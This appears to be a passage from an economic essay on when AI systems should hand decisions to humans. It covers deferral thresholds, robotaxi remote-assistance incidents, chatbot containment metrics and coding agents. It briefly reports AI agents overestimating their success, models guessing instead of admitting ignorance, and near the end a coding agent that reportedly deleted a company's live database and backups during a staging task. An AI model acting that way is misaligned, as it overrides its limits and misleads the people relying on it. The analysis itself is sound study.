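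This threshold is very low because help costs far less than the loss. If an error cost only $20, as a wrong grocery order might, paying 50 cents for help would be worthwhile only when *p* was above about one in 40.

### From Chow's reject option to learning to defer

In 1970, C. K. Chow published the best rule for a pattern recognition program that may decline to classify an item, such as a smudged postcode on an envelope. Engineers call this the reject option. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) describes the version later researchers adopted. If the penalty is 1 for an error and *c* for declining, the program should answer only when its confidence is at least 1 − *c*. When *c* is 0.05, the required confidence is 95 percent.

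*Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) relates Chow's threshold to the extra cost of declining divided by the extra cost of being wrong, both measured against the cost of being right. If being right costs nothing, this ratio is *c*/*L*, so Chow's rule is the formula above with *q* set to zero.

Leaving out *q* means assuming that the person is always right, or at least equally good at every case. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, dropped that assumption and called the result "learning to defer". One of their examples is a program that detects melanoma but often misses a type without pigment. Chow's rule would send the low-confidence cases to a doctor. But if the doctor is even worse at recognising this type, the program should decide even when its confidence is low. If a doctor is biased against some group of patients, a less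 biased program should also hand over fewer of that group's cases.

Mozannar and Sontag proved that when help is free, the machine should hand over a case only if its expected error is at least as high as the expert's. Their framework also allows for a cost of consulting the expert, which raises the threshold to *q* + *c*/*L*.

They also showed why a developer shouldn't train the machine first and decide afterwards when it should hand over. In their example, an expert classifies the larger of two groups perfectly, while the machine can only separate cases with a straight line. If the developer trains the machine on both groups, it will probably classify neither well. Training it together with the handover rule lets it leave the larger group to the expert and specialise in the other. A firm may therefore have a good reason to keep sending the same kind of case to people for years.

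People's accuracy can also change during a shift. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) models it as depending on how many cases a person has already handled. If tiredness raised the robotaxi agent's *q* from 0.0001 to 0.0003, the right threshold would rise from 0.00015 to 0.00035.

### When the people are busy

If every agent is busy, a new request takes an agent away from other work, so the cost of help should also include the value of the agent's next-best use. If that value is $5, the full cost of a request rises to $5.50, and the threshold becomes 0.0001 + 5.50/10,000 = 0.00065.

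A car whose chance of a harmful error is 0.0004 should ask for help on a quiet day, because 50 cents of help prevents $3 of expected harm. During the shortage it should act alone, because the agent can do $5 worth of good elsewhere. Requests fall and some extra harm follows, but moving the agent to this car would make matters worse overall. So a drop in requests doesn't by itself prove under-escalation.

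Wu, Kher and Smyth (2026), in *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints*, call this extra cost a "shadow price". They proved that if a hospital can send only a tenth of its scans to a radiologist, it should choose the tenth on which the radiologist has the largest advantage over the program. These may not be the scans on which the program does worst. Suppose the program is right on 60 percent of one kind of scan and the radiologist on 65 percent, while on another kind the program is right 80 percent of the time and the radiologist 99 percent. Sending the radiologist a scan of the second kind prevents almost four times as many errors on average, even though the program is wrong more often on the first kind.

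The threshold for asking for help should vary with the workload. Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, criticise platforms for using fixed cut-offs to choose posts for human review. Their algorithm weighs the expected harm of deciding without a reviewer against the delay that one more post would cause, estimated from the number of similar posts already waiting. It so sends reviewers more of the doubtful posts at quiet times and fewer during a surge. In simulations, the algorithm did substantially better than rules that ignored the queue.

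In *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026) reached a similar result for a language model that can pass questions to a human expert. Their tests assign a penalty of 1 to a wrong answer and 0.25 to a review. If the expert can always reply at once, the system should ask whenever the model's answer is less than 75 percent likely to be right. They also tested an expert who completes a review in only 35 percent of rounds, with a small penalty for every question left waiting. Their formula implies that the system should never ask this expert when the answer is more than about 69 percent likely to be right, even if the queue is empty. This threshold falls as the queue grows.

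A queue can also form when one person supervises several AI agents. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) gives the example of two coding agents that stop at the same moment. One needs to know which time zone defines a business day, and the other whether customers can combine a coupon with a loyalty discount. Either agent might find its answer in existing records, but searching takes time and may fail. The paper proves that no rule that considers each agent separately is optimal, because a question one agent could have answered itself may delay another that only the person can answer. An agent with other work can sometimes ask earlier, since it can carry on while it waits.

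In 864 simulated cases, Wang and colleagues' coordinated policy cut total costs by an average of 18 to 31 percent compared with three standard rules for when to ask. They mention that the restaurant-booking company OpenTable can already change its customer-service agents' escalation thresholds when staff are short.

### Why a firm might set the bar too high

If the robotaxi firm bears only a fifth of the loss, and other road users and the public bear the rest, an error costs the firm $2,000. Its threshold is then 0.0001 + 0.50/2,000 = 0.00035.

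| Whose costs count | Cost of a request | Loss from an error | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone's, with agents free | $0.50 | $10,000 | 0.00015 |
| Only the firm's, with agents free | $0.50 | $2,000 | 0.00035 |
| Everyone's, with agents scarce | $5.50 | $10,000 | 0.00065 |

When agents are available, the system should ask for help whenever *p* is between 0.00015 and 0.00035, but it doesn't. Over a million cases in which *p* is 0.00025, not asking saves the firm $500,000 on help but causes 150 more harmful errors, which cost $1.5 million. The firm pays $300,000 of that, so it ends up $200,000 better off, while other people lose $1.2 million.

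*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) makes the same argument about AI in general. A firm will rationally use AI output without checking it if checking would cost more than the firm itself expects to lose from failures, and others bear the rest of the risk. The model is theoretical, so it doesn't measure how often firms act on this incentive.

The incentive to ask for too little help can be hard to find in the software's settings. If a firm bears a fifth of every loss, each request is worth a fifth as much to it as to society, but the ranking of requests by value stays the same. The firm would hire fewer agents than one that bore the whole loss, but if both had the same number of fully busy agents, they would use them in the same way. The ranking is wrong only if the firm's share varies, for instance if it pays in full for an injured passenger but almost nothing when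 its car delays an ambulance.

Even a firm that bears the whole loss may misjudge the threshold, because it pays for help every day but rarely sees the harm from missed cases. Suppose a small fleet stops asking for help with 1,000 cases a week in which *p* is 0.00025. Over four weeks, it saves $2,000 and adds $6,000 of expected harm. But it still has a 37 percent chance of having no harmful errors in these cases during that time, so a manager could easily conclude that the change was safe. In other kinds of work, the harm can take much longer to appear. Catalini and colleagues give the example of computer code that passes every test but contains a vulnerability that goes unnoticed until something triggers it.

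### Overconfident software

A firm may also get too few requests, even with the right threshold, if its software underestimates *p*. Chow's rule requires exact probabilities, which nobody has in practice. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that the rule is not optimal when the estimates contain errors.

AI agents tend to overestimate their chances of success. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) found that some agents predicted a 77 percent chance of success but succeeded only 22 percent of the time. Estimates were most accurate when the agents were asked to look for bugs in the work. In *Blind Spots* (2026), models estimated their chances of completing computer tasks before they started. Every model overestimated its chances, by an average of 13 to 41 percentage points depending on the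 model.

These figures are for whole tasks and don't measure how well a car estimates a one-in-several-thousand risk at a junction. But a car that underestimates that risk will also ask for help too rarely. If *p* is really 0.0003 and the software estimates 0.0001, the car won't ask, even though the firm has correctly set the threshold at 0.00015. Koopman thinks many robotaxi incidents happen because the car didn't recognise that it needed to ask. For example, it might fail to recognise a pedestrian whose clothes are an unusual colour, and not register that anything was unfamiliar.

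Asking for help less often can also keep a system from discovering its mistakes. Saketos and colleagues point out that the system learns whether an answer was right only when an expert reviews it. If it overestimates its accuracy on some kind of question, it stops sending those questions to experts and never gets the answers that would correct it.

The study measured confidence by having a language model answer each question 20 times and counting how often it gave the same answer. On medical exam questions, when two small models gave the same answer all 20 times, they were right only 79 and 68 percent of the time. A system that treated the rate of agreement as the probability of being right had 20 to 65 times as much avoidable cost on those questions as the best algorithm that learned from expert reviews. The same approach worked fairly well on two sets of mathematics questions, where agreement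 was a better guide to accuracy.

### Training and targets that discourage requests

A language model may learn not to ask for help long before a firm sets any threshold. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) attributes models' guessing to tests that give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 20 percent chance of being right scores 0.2 points on average and admitting ignorance scores none, so a model trained to do well on such tests should always guess.

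Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, tested whether models recognise when they need to ask for help. They removed essential information, such as how short a "quick pit stop" has to be, from programming and database tasks, and let the models ask a simulated person for it. Four leading models from early 2026 completed 75 to 89 percent of the tasks when they had all the information, but only 4 to 24 percent when they had to work out what to ask.

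The test shows that training can reduce the problem, though it doesn't prove that past training caused it. Trinh and his co-authors gave a smaller model 0.3 points for each useful question and took away 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. A question was therefore worth asking if it had more than a 25 percent chance of being useful, leaving aside a final bonus for the share of missing information the model found. The model learned to ask more of the right questions and fewer useless ones, and it completed more tasks. Training on database tasks also improved its questions on programming tasks, and vice versa.

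*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that moderate rewards for "I don't know" can significantly reduce wrong answers without making a model much less useful. The size of the reward controls this trade-off, so a developer who sets the reward also sets the threshold for escalation, perhaps without realizing it.

Targets for staff can have a similar effect. Koopman warns that measuring how often a robotaxi asks for help is bad for safety if the company is under pressure to reduce that number. A team that has to halve requests by the end of the quarter may not have time to improve the software, but it can raise the threshold in an afternoon.

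### When a firm asks too often

Liability pushes the threshold back down by making the firm bear more of the loss. If the firm's share rises from a fifth to a half, its threshold falls from 0.00035 to 0.0002. Catalini and colleagues also expect liability and insurance rules to make firms willing to spend more on checking. Liability works only if victims can show that the firm caused the harm, which is much easier after a collision than after a moderation system has left up a post that led to months of bullying.

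A firm may also lose its permit. Koopman warns that a company that reduces human involvement too far could go out of business after one widely reported crash. If one harmful error in 1,000 leads to a suspension that costs the firm $50 million, the expected cost of each error rises by $50,000. A firm that already bears $2,000 per error then faces an expected cost of $52,000, and its threshold falls to about 0.00011.

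That is below the correct 0.00015, so the firm now asks too often. When *p* is 0.00012, it spends 50 cents to prevent 20 cents of expected harm. Some of this caution may be worthwhile if a suspension would also hurt passengers who rely on the service. But regulators are more likely to suspend a firm's permit over a dramatic accident than over thousands of short traffic delays, so the firm could ask too often about collisions and too seldom about blocked lanes.

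An agent's answer can also improve later decisions. If this improvement is worth *v*, the threshold becomes *q* + (*c* − *v*)/*L*. If *v* is 20 cents, the robotaxi's threshold falls from 0.00015 to 0.00013. If *v* is greater than *c*, the car should sometimes ask even when the agent is no more likely than the car to be right.

Lykouris and Weng's algorithm sends reviewers some posts mainly to learn from their decisions, but it keeps at most one such post waiting to save reviewers' time. Saketos and colleagues' system treats the model as unreliable until enough reviews suggest otherwise. Both methods lead to more requests early on, when the system has the most to learn. A firm that expands into a new city should therefore expect many requests at first and fewer later, even if its attitude to risk never changes. If the firm keeps the early threshold after the system has learned what it can,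 the system will ask too often.

A firm may also ask too often if it ignores the cost to other people. A robotaxi that stops in a lane to wait for an answer delays everyone behind it. If that delay costs other drivers $2, the full cost of a request is $2.50 and the correct threshold is 0.00035. A firm that counts only its own 50 cents but bears the whole loss will set the threshold at 0.00015. Koopman adds that the more cautious a system is, the larger the surge of requests may be when something goes wrong across a whole city, as in San Francisco's blackout.

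### How to tell under-escalation from better software

A system asks for help too rarely if, in the cases where it didn't ask, a person would have prevented enough harm to justify asking. The threshold alone doesn't show this. In the robotaxi example, a threshold of 0.00035 is too high if the firm is ignoring four fifths of the loss, but right if the agents are tired or if each request costs other drivers $2.

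Suppose a fleet has 100,000 doubtful cases a week and asks for help in 10,000 of them. In the other 90,000, the chance of a harmful error is 0.00005. The number of requests then halves, either because the software has improved or because the firm has raised the threshold for asking.

| | Before | Software improves | Firm raises the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests per week | 10,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
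| Chance of harm in each of the 5,000 cases that no longer lead to a request | 0.0001, with help | 0.00005 | 0.0004 |
| Harm that asking would prevent in each of these cases | – | None | $3 |
| Expected harmful errors per week, in all cases | 5.5 | 5.25 | 7 |

If the software has improved, the cars now do better alone than with an agent's help, so asking would waste money. If the firm has only raised the threshold for asking, it saves $2,500 a week on help but causes an extra $15,000 of harm.

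To find out which has happened, the firm could send agents a small random sample of the cases its software would have handled alone. It would record what the software planned to do and what the agent advised, and have specialists judge both later. The firm could then estimate *p* and *q* for cases in which the software normally doesn't ask for help. The sample would also provide the feedback that Saketos and colleagues say a system loses when it stops asking.

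Sampling 1,000 cases a week costs only about $500, but harmful errors are so rare that the results take a long time to become clear. At a rate of 0.0004 per case, the sample would contain one harmful error every two and a half weeks on average, and finding ten would take about six months. A firm would learn faster by concentrating on cases just below the threshold and also counting less serious problems, such as plans that would have led to hard braking.

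It also has to compare the results with the full cost of asking, including the value of the agents' next-best use. If agents are so scarce that this value is $5, the firm is right not to ask about the 5,000 cases in the last column, because the agents can do more good elsewhere. A shortage can justify a higher threshold for an evening, but if it lasts all year, the firm has hired too few agents. One more agent who answered 60 requests an hour, each preventing $5.50 of harm, would prevent $330 of harm an hour at a cost of about $32.

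## Do self-driving vehicles ask for help too seldom?

Self-driving vehicles have caused harm because they didn't ask for help or didn't wait for it. But no official investigation has found that a company discouraged requests to save money. In several well-documented cases, the vehicle got help and the remote assistant made the mistake.

| Case | Did a person help? | Was cost a cause? |
|---|---|---|
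| Uber test car, Tempe, 2018 | The software gave the operator on board no warning | Not documented for the delayed braking; only inferred for the removal of a second operator |
| Cruise robotaxi, San Francisco, 2023 | The car moved without waiting for help | No evidence |
| Waymo cars passing school buses, autumn 2025 | No help reported | Waymo documents a different cause |
| Wet concrete, fireworks and floods | Usually unknown | Only inferred |
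| Waymo car at a red light, 2024 | Yes, wrongly | No evidence |
| Waymo car and a school bus, January 2026 | Yes, wrongly | No evidence so far |
| Five Tesla crashes, from July 2025 | Yes, a person was driving remotely | Only inferred, for the choice of remote driving |

### Uber's fatal crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using to test its self-driving software killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona. The only operator in the car had been on the drive for only about 19 minutes. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates serious transport accidents in the United States, published its final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, in 2019.

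According to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*, the software treated Herzberg as a new object each time it reclassified her, so it lost track of her path and couldn't predict the collision. About a second before impact, it detected that a collision was unavoidable. Hard braking could still have made the impact less severe, but "action suppression", a feature Uber's engineers had added to avoid unnecessary extreme manoeuvres, held back the braking.

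KQED quotes a similar reason from the NTSB's preliminary report. Uber had disabled emergency braking while the computer was driving "to reduce the potential for erratic vehicle behavior". Uber relied on the operator to step in but had not designed the system to alert them.

The documented reason for the delay was therefore to prevent false alarms. A company that dislikes needless braking will want the software to meet a higher threshold of certainty before it brakes. But the price of human help can't explain why the operator got no alert. The operator was already in the car, so an alert would have added nothing to wages, although frequent false alerts might have taught operators to ignore them.

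Cost is a more plausible motive for Uber's decision to cut the number of operators in each test car from two to one. At $30 an hour per operator, the change would have saved $30 for every hour of testing. The NTSB found that managers could review how operators behaved but rarely did, and that removing the second operator made this weak oversight worse. That finding doesn't give Uber's reason for the change, so the financial motive is an inference. The NTSB named the operator's distraction by a phone as the probable cause of the crash and listed Uber's poor oversight among the contributing factors.

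### Cruise's car moved before anyone could help

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which also hit her. According to Luu's notes on the law firm Quinn Emanuel's investigation for Cruise, the robotaxi stopped, then moved off again with the woman stuck underneath and dragged her 20 feet.

The engineering firm Exponent concluded that the car could not have predicted the accident, according to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*. The car dragged the pedestrian because its software had wrongly labelled the crash a side collision and begun to pull over, Fortune (2024) reports. Pulling over is sensible after a minor side collision because it clears the lane.

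Koopman criticises the car for moving without waiting for remote help. Cruise's remote staff noticed something. The Autopian quotes one account that "you could see and hear the bumps" and another that the car "was already pulling over to the side". Quinn Emanuel interviewed 88 employees and contractors and reviewed more than 200,000 documents, according to Cruise, but could not establish exactly what the remote team had seen.

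Even an alert agent would probably have been too late, because a car moving at 5 mph covers 20 feet in under three seconds. Remote help could have prevented the dragging only if Cruise had programmed the car to stay where it was until someone had looked at the scene.

Cruise is unlikely to have left this out to save money on agents. Collisions are rare and need staff attention anyway, so waiting for an agent after each one would have added almost nothing to its labour costs. It seems more likely that Cruise wanted to keep traffic moving, but that is also an inference.

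In January 2026, by contrast, a Waymo car stopped in its lane almost immediately after hitting a child near a school in Santa Monica, California. According to the NTSB, the car had been travelling at 17 mph before it braked. A remote agent called 911 and later gave the car directions to the kerb. The child reported minor injuries.

Waymo doesn't always require this order, though. In its letter to Senator Markey, it wrote that a request for an agent to confirm a collision should arrive within about a tenth of a second, but that the car will pull over with or without confirmation. The car therefore still has to detect without help when moving would be dangerous.

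### Situations the software doesn't recognise

According to Koopman, cars from two robotaxi companies have driven into freshly poured concrete because the construction markings differed too much from those in the cars' training data. On 4 July 2026, at least two Waymo cars in San Francisco drove over exploding fireworks, and one caught fire, according to Small. Several Waymo cars also got stuck on flooded streets in the Bay Area that November, as described above. The Next Web's *Robotaxis are scaling faster than they can fix the problems* reports that Waymo recalled 3,900 cars over their behaviour in construction zones, and that federal regulators documented a "clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with first responders.

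Public accounts of these incidents rarely mention whether the car asked for help. Some of the incidents look like failures to ask, but a robotaxi that blocks a fire engine may have asked and be waiting for an answer, as some cars were during San Francisco's blackout. The number of incidents at emergency scenes therefore can't show how often cars fail to ask.

A lower escalation threshold wouldn't necessarily have helped either. Suppose a car mistakes wet concrete for ordinary road and estimates the chance of a harmful error at 0.00001. With the threshold of 0.00015 from the robotaxi example above, it won't request help. The company would have to cut the threshold to less than a fifteenth of that, and the cars would then also request help on many stretches of ordinary road. Training the software to recognise wet concrete would be much more useful.

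*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a Waymo recall notice published by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, gives the most detailed account of confident errors. American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights or an extended stop arm. Waymo's cars are also designed to avoid obstructing buses and other priority vehicles. In September 2025, Waymo deployed software that changed how its cars predict what other road users will do. Some cars then stopped or slowed for a school bus, wrongly determined that they were in its way, and drove on while the stop arm was still out. Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions related to this behaviour.

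So the documented cause is a software change, and the notice contains nothing about the cost of agents or any request for help. This cause even conflicts with part of the incentive argument, according to which a firm will care too little about delaying other people, because here the software gave too much weight to avoiding such delays.

Waymo finished installing a fix on 17 November 2025, but the violations continued. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 cars in November 2026 because most of the incidents it had identified happened after the fix. NHTSA will examine whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents. According to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), Waymo says it has had no citations since March.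 That is mildly encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, when few school buses run.

### When the person gives the wrong answer

At least one of the later violations happened after a car had asked for help. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of it. On the morning of 12 January 2026, a school bus in Austin, Texas, was picking up pupils with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for it.

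The Waymo car sent a remote agent in Novi, Michigan, the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent answered "No", and the car then drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Five human drivers also passed the bus illegally, four of them before the Waymo car did, and there was no crash.

Asking for help made the outcome worse here, because the car had already done the right thing by stopping. It could have waited for the bus to leave, which would probably have delayed an empty car by a minute or two. But one wrong answer can't show whether such requests do more harm than good. Agents may have correctly identified hundreds of other school buses, and Waymo has published no error rate.

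Markey's office asked whether this agent had a US driving licence and whether a slow connection had delivered outdated information. Neither looks like a promising explanation, because the agent worked in Michigan and the bus's stop arms were still out when the car drove past. A more useful question is why a single "No" was enough to make the car go.

Waymo could require two agents to agree before a car passes a possible school bus. If each agent wrongly answers "No" once in 1,000 cases, and their errors are independent, both will be wrong once in a million cases. A blurred image could mislead both agents, so the improvement would be smaller than that. The second answer would cost about 27 cents, which is little compared with the possible harm to a child.

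The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months, so it may not appear until 2027 or later.

Less is known about the red-light case of January 2024, in which a moped rider fell. According to Koopman, the agent had told the Waymo car that a red light was green. He asks whether the agent would have faced a lawsuit if somebody had been seriously injured, since a person who decides to enter a junction on red usually gets the blame as the driver. His account doesn't explain why the agent misread the signal or how quickly the agent answered, so it doesn't show whether time pressure was a cause.

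### Tesla's crashes under remote driving

Remote driving can cause damage more directly. In *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, the commentator Motorhead (2026) analyzed NHTSA data and counted five crashes in which a remote operator was driving a Tesla robotaxi. In four of them, the car had stopped or couldn't proceed before the operator took over.

In July 2025, a remote operator drove a Tesla up a kerb and into a metal fence at 8 mph. In January 2026, another drove one into a construction barricade at 9 mph. In both cases, a safety monitor, an employee on board, had requested help. Electrek (2026) describes these crashes and a later one in Houston. Tesla's description of the barricade crash, reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*, mentions only a scraped fender and tyre.

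These five crashes were about 12 percent of the 43 that Tesla's robotaxis had between July 2025 and September 2026. Remote driving is Tesla's last resort, so it presumably accounts for far less than 12 percent of the miles. If it accounted for 1 percent, the cars would crash about 13 times as often per mile under remote driving as under the software. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the operators, because they take over in awkward places where the software is already stuck. Electrek notes that Tesla doesn't disclose how often operators intervene, so nobody outside the company can calculate the actual rate.

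Motorhead found that none of more than 2,700 crash reports from Waymo and Zoox described a remote operator driving. Neither company lets its agents drive in normal service, so this result is expected and doesn't show that their agents' advice is safer.

Cost may have influenced Tesla's choice of help. Sending an employee to move a stuck car would be slower and usually more expensive than remote driving, but that person could see the fence. A company can thus choose a cheaper kind of help even if its cars ask for help just as often. However, this choice isn't listed as the cause in any crash report.

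Markey had also asked each company to describe any crash or near miss in which remote assistance played a part. Tesla skipped this question in the numbered answers of its March 2026 reply, although its first two crashes during remote driving had already happened. Waymo and May Mobility declined to answer, citing confidentiality, and Motional said it had had no such event.

### Do companies reward agents for answering quickly?

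The letters to Markey describe how companies assess their agents.

| Company | What it assesses | What follows a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Correctness and handling time | Instant loss of certification, then retraining |
| Motional | Successful completion, and the time to connect and resolve a request | Not stated |
| Aurora | Efficiency and performance with its software tools | An investigation, which may lead to changes in tools or procedures |
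| May Mobility | Accuracy, decision-making and adherence to protocol | Simulation and counselling; dismissal for severe or persistent problems |
| Tesla | Whether the agent took the correct action, in random audits | Coaching before a return to duty |

None of the letters mentions a target time per request or a bonus for speed. But agents who know that their employer times them may hurry anyway, and speed is much easier to measure than correctness. If an agent makes one mistake in 1,000 answers, gives 200 answers a shift, and has 2 percent of them checked, a check will catch a mistake about once every 250 shifts, or roughly once a year. The agent's average handling time is fairly clear after a single shift, so a supervisor who tries to weigh speed and correctness equally will still have far more evidence about speed.

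The design of the request can add to the pressure. Approving a Motional car's proposed plan is probably quicker than drawing up an alternative, so measuring how long requests take to resolve favours approval.

Hurrying remote agents saves very little money. At $32 an hour, ten more seconds of an agent's time cost about 9 cents, and keeping the vehicle still for those ten seconds costs perhaps 7 cents in lost fares. If a harmful error costs $10,000, the extra time is worthwhile if it prevents at least one error in about 60,000 answers.

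Handling time still matters for safety, because a car may block a lane while it waits. Companies also need to measure it to decide how many agents to employ. They could measure it without using it to judge individual agents.

Waymo's instant decertification pushes agents in the opposite direction, toward caution. An agent who could lose certification for one wrong answer has a strong reason to look carefully, or to tell the car to stay put when in doubt. Staying put would have been the correct choice at the school bus, but could block traffic elsewhere. The penalty might also discourage agents from reporting their own mistakes. Aurora investigates how errors happen and has a policy against retaliation for reporting safety concerns, which seems a better way to learn from them.

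A company could also mix recordings with known answers into the queue, such as a clip of a school bus with its lights flashing. If these made up 1 percent of an agent's 200 requests per shift, the company would get about 500 test results per agent per year. It could then measure how accurately agents answer dangerous questions without waiting for real mistakes.

There is no evidence that haste caused the wrong answer in Austin. The NTSB's preliminary account doesn't include how long the agent took or how clear the image was, details that would help establish whether the agent rushed, couldn't see the signals or misunderstood the question.

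### How good are the companies' replies?

Waymo's best reply is that its cars ask for help even when they could confidently proceed. A company that only wanted to minimise requests wouldn't program its cars this way. But the policy can change with the workload, as it did when Waymo cut back its cars' requests at dark traffic lights after the blackout.

Waymo says that most requests resolve themselves, which suggests that the cars ask early but doesn't show that the software resolved each question correctly. Waymo could let agents finish answering a random sample of these requests and compare their answers with what the cars did. Without this check, a car that has become wrongly confident looks the same as one that has worked out the answer.

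Waymo's requests for help per mile may be falling because its software has improved, though a higher threshold for asking could also explain the decline. Zoox says that when its agents become too busy, it can reduce the number of available robotaxis, bring in more agents or transfer sessions to another centre. These measures reduce a company's need to raise the threshold when agents are scarce.

The last reply is Waymo's safety record. The company told Markey that over its first 127 million driverless miles, its cars had 90 percent fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than human drivers in the same areas. This is good evidence that its cars don't routinely fail to ask for help when somebody's life is at risk. It is much weaker evidence about less severe harm, because the figure doesn't count cases where a car delays an ambulance or passes a school bus without hitting anybody. Cars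 can also have 90 percent fewer serious crashes than human drivers and still ask too seldom, if a few more cheap requests would prevent some of the remaining crashes.

### Data that would distinguish better software from a higher threshold

Replaying recorded scenes could give a robotaxi company a faster answer than the random sampling described above. The company could run this year's software on the sensor data from, for example, 10,000 scenes in which last year's software asked for help. If the new version asks for help in only 5,000 of them, the company can compare the two versions' risk estimates and thresholds for the other 5,000.

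| | Last year | This year, if the software changed | This year, if the threshold changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated chance of a harmful error | 0.0003 | 0.00005 | 0.0003 |
| Threshold for asking | 0.00015 | 0.00015 | 0.0005 |
| Does the car ask? | Yes | No | No |

A lower estimate could still be wrong, because the new software may just be more confident. Specialists would have to check its plans against what the recordings show, such as whether the light was red. Replay is also limited because a recorded cyclist can't react if the car moves differently. It works best for questions about what is in the scene, which include some of the most dangerous ones.

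Investigators need different data, showing for each incident whether the car sent a request, what the request was, how long the agent took to answer and whether the car followed the answer. NHTSA could then use these data to sort the school bus incidents that happened after Waymo's fix. If most of the cars sent no request, Waymo should improve their ability to recognise school buses or lower the threshold for requesting help. Sending more requests to the same agents could make the problem worse if most of the cars had requested help and received a wrong answer.

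## Do chatbots and software agents hand over to people often enough?

Software agents, which carry out tasks such as writing code for a user, have tended to interrupt users too often about routine commands and too rarely to ask what they want. Companies have a clearer financial reason to keep customer-service chatbots from handing over to people, but there is much less public evidence of how often those chatbots should have handed over.

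### How a contract can discourage a handover

A company that puts a chatbot in front of its support staff usually tracks the containment rate, the share of conversations that never reach a person, including those where the customer gave up. Suppose that in 1,000 conversations the bot solves 600 problems, 250 customers reach a member of staff and 150 leave without an answer. The containment rate is 75 percent, although the bot helped only 60 percent of customers. If the company makes the button for reaching staff harder to find and 100 more customers give up, the containment rate rises to 85 percent, although the bot still solves only 600 problems.

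Some vendors charge the company for each conversation their bot resolves. In the next example, the company has 1,000 difficult conversations, and the bot would answer 60 percent of them correctly. The vendor charges $1 per resolution, a staff member costs $5 per conversation and is always right, and a wrong answer costs the customer $15 in lost time and late fees.

| | Bot hands over all 1,000 | Bot answers all 1,000 |
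|---|---|---|
| Vendor's revenue | $0 | $600–1,000 |
| Company's spending on staff and vendor | $5,000 | $600–1,000 |
| Customers' losses | $0 | $6,000 |

The vendor earns $600 if the contract counts only solved problems, and $1,000 if it also counts customers who leave without complaining. Handing over would be better overall, because $5,000 of staff time would prevent $6,000 of losses to customers. But the vendor would lose all its revenue from these conversations, and the company would pay at least $4,000 more than if the bot kept them. The company has a financial reason to prefer handing over only if it would otherwise bear at least two thirds of the customers' losses through refunds, repeat calls or lost business.

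Charging per resolution still has an advantage over charging per conversation, which pays the vendor the same however bad the bot is. A contract could count only resolutions that customers confirm, and pay the same fee for a prompt handover when the bot can't help. The vendor would then have no reason to keep customers from reaching a person, though the company using the bot still would.

In a 2023 report on chatbots in consumer finance, the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau warned that bank customers could get stuck in loops of unhelpful answers with no way to reach a person. The report drew on complaints, which show that this happens but not how often.

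Klarna, a Swedish payments company, is the best-known case of a firm changing its mind. In February 2024, it announced that its AI assistant had handled two thirds of its customer-service chats in its first month, equivalent to the work of 700 full-time agents. It also claimed that customers were as satisfied as with human agents and that repeat enquiries had fallen by 25 percent. In May 2025, its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that Klarna was recruiting people again so that customers could always speak to a person. He said the company had given cost too much weight when organising the work, which lowered quality. Chum (2026) wrote in *Klarna zwolniła 700 pracowników* ("Klarna laid off 700 workers") that the company had laid off hundreds of workers and then found that complicated cases needed experts. The figure of 700 was originally Klarna's estimate of the assistant's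 workload and doesn't show that the company dismissed that many people.

Klarna's early results are compatible with its later change of course. Most customers ask easy questions, so average satisfaction can stay steady even if the few with a disputed payment are served badly. Siemiatkowski's remark is unusually direct evidence that cost can lead a firm to use too little human help. But he was talking about how Klarna organised its customer service in general, so the remark doesn't show that the bot's threshold for handing over was too high.

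### Asking, guessing or stopping

A software agent with an unclear instruction has a similar choice. Suppose a developer tells an agent to delete "the old test database" and three databases fit that description. The agent can ask which one, guess, or stop without asking, in which case the developer may find out an hour later that nothing has happened.

If the developer's time costs $60 an hour, an interruption that takes five minutes, including the time to get back to other work, costs $5. If a wrong guess would take the developer an hour to undo, the threshold rule from the robotaxi example implies that the agent should ask whenever its guess has more than a one in 12 chance of being wrong. If a wrong guess would destroy data worth $6,000, the agent should ask whenever that chance is more than one in 1,200.

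The user of a software agent deals with its interruptions and bears most of the damage from its mistakes, so the developer doesn't save on wages when the agent asks for help less often. But the developer may sell more subscriptions if the agent finishes work without bothering people. Some of the harm falls on outsiders. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an incident at PocketOS, which provides software that car-rental businesses rely on. An agent was reportedly working on a task meant for a staging environment, a copy used for testing, when it deleted the company's live database and its backups. This disrupted the rental businesses.

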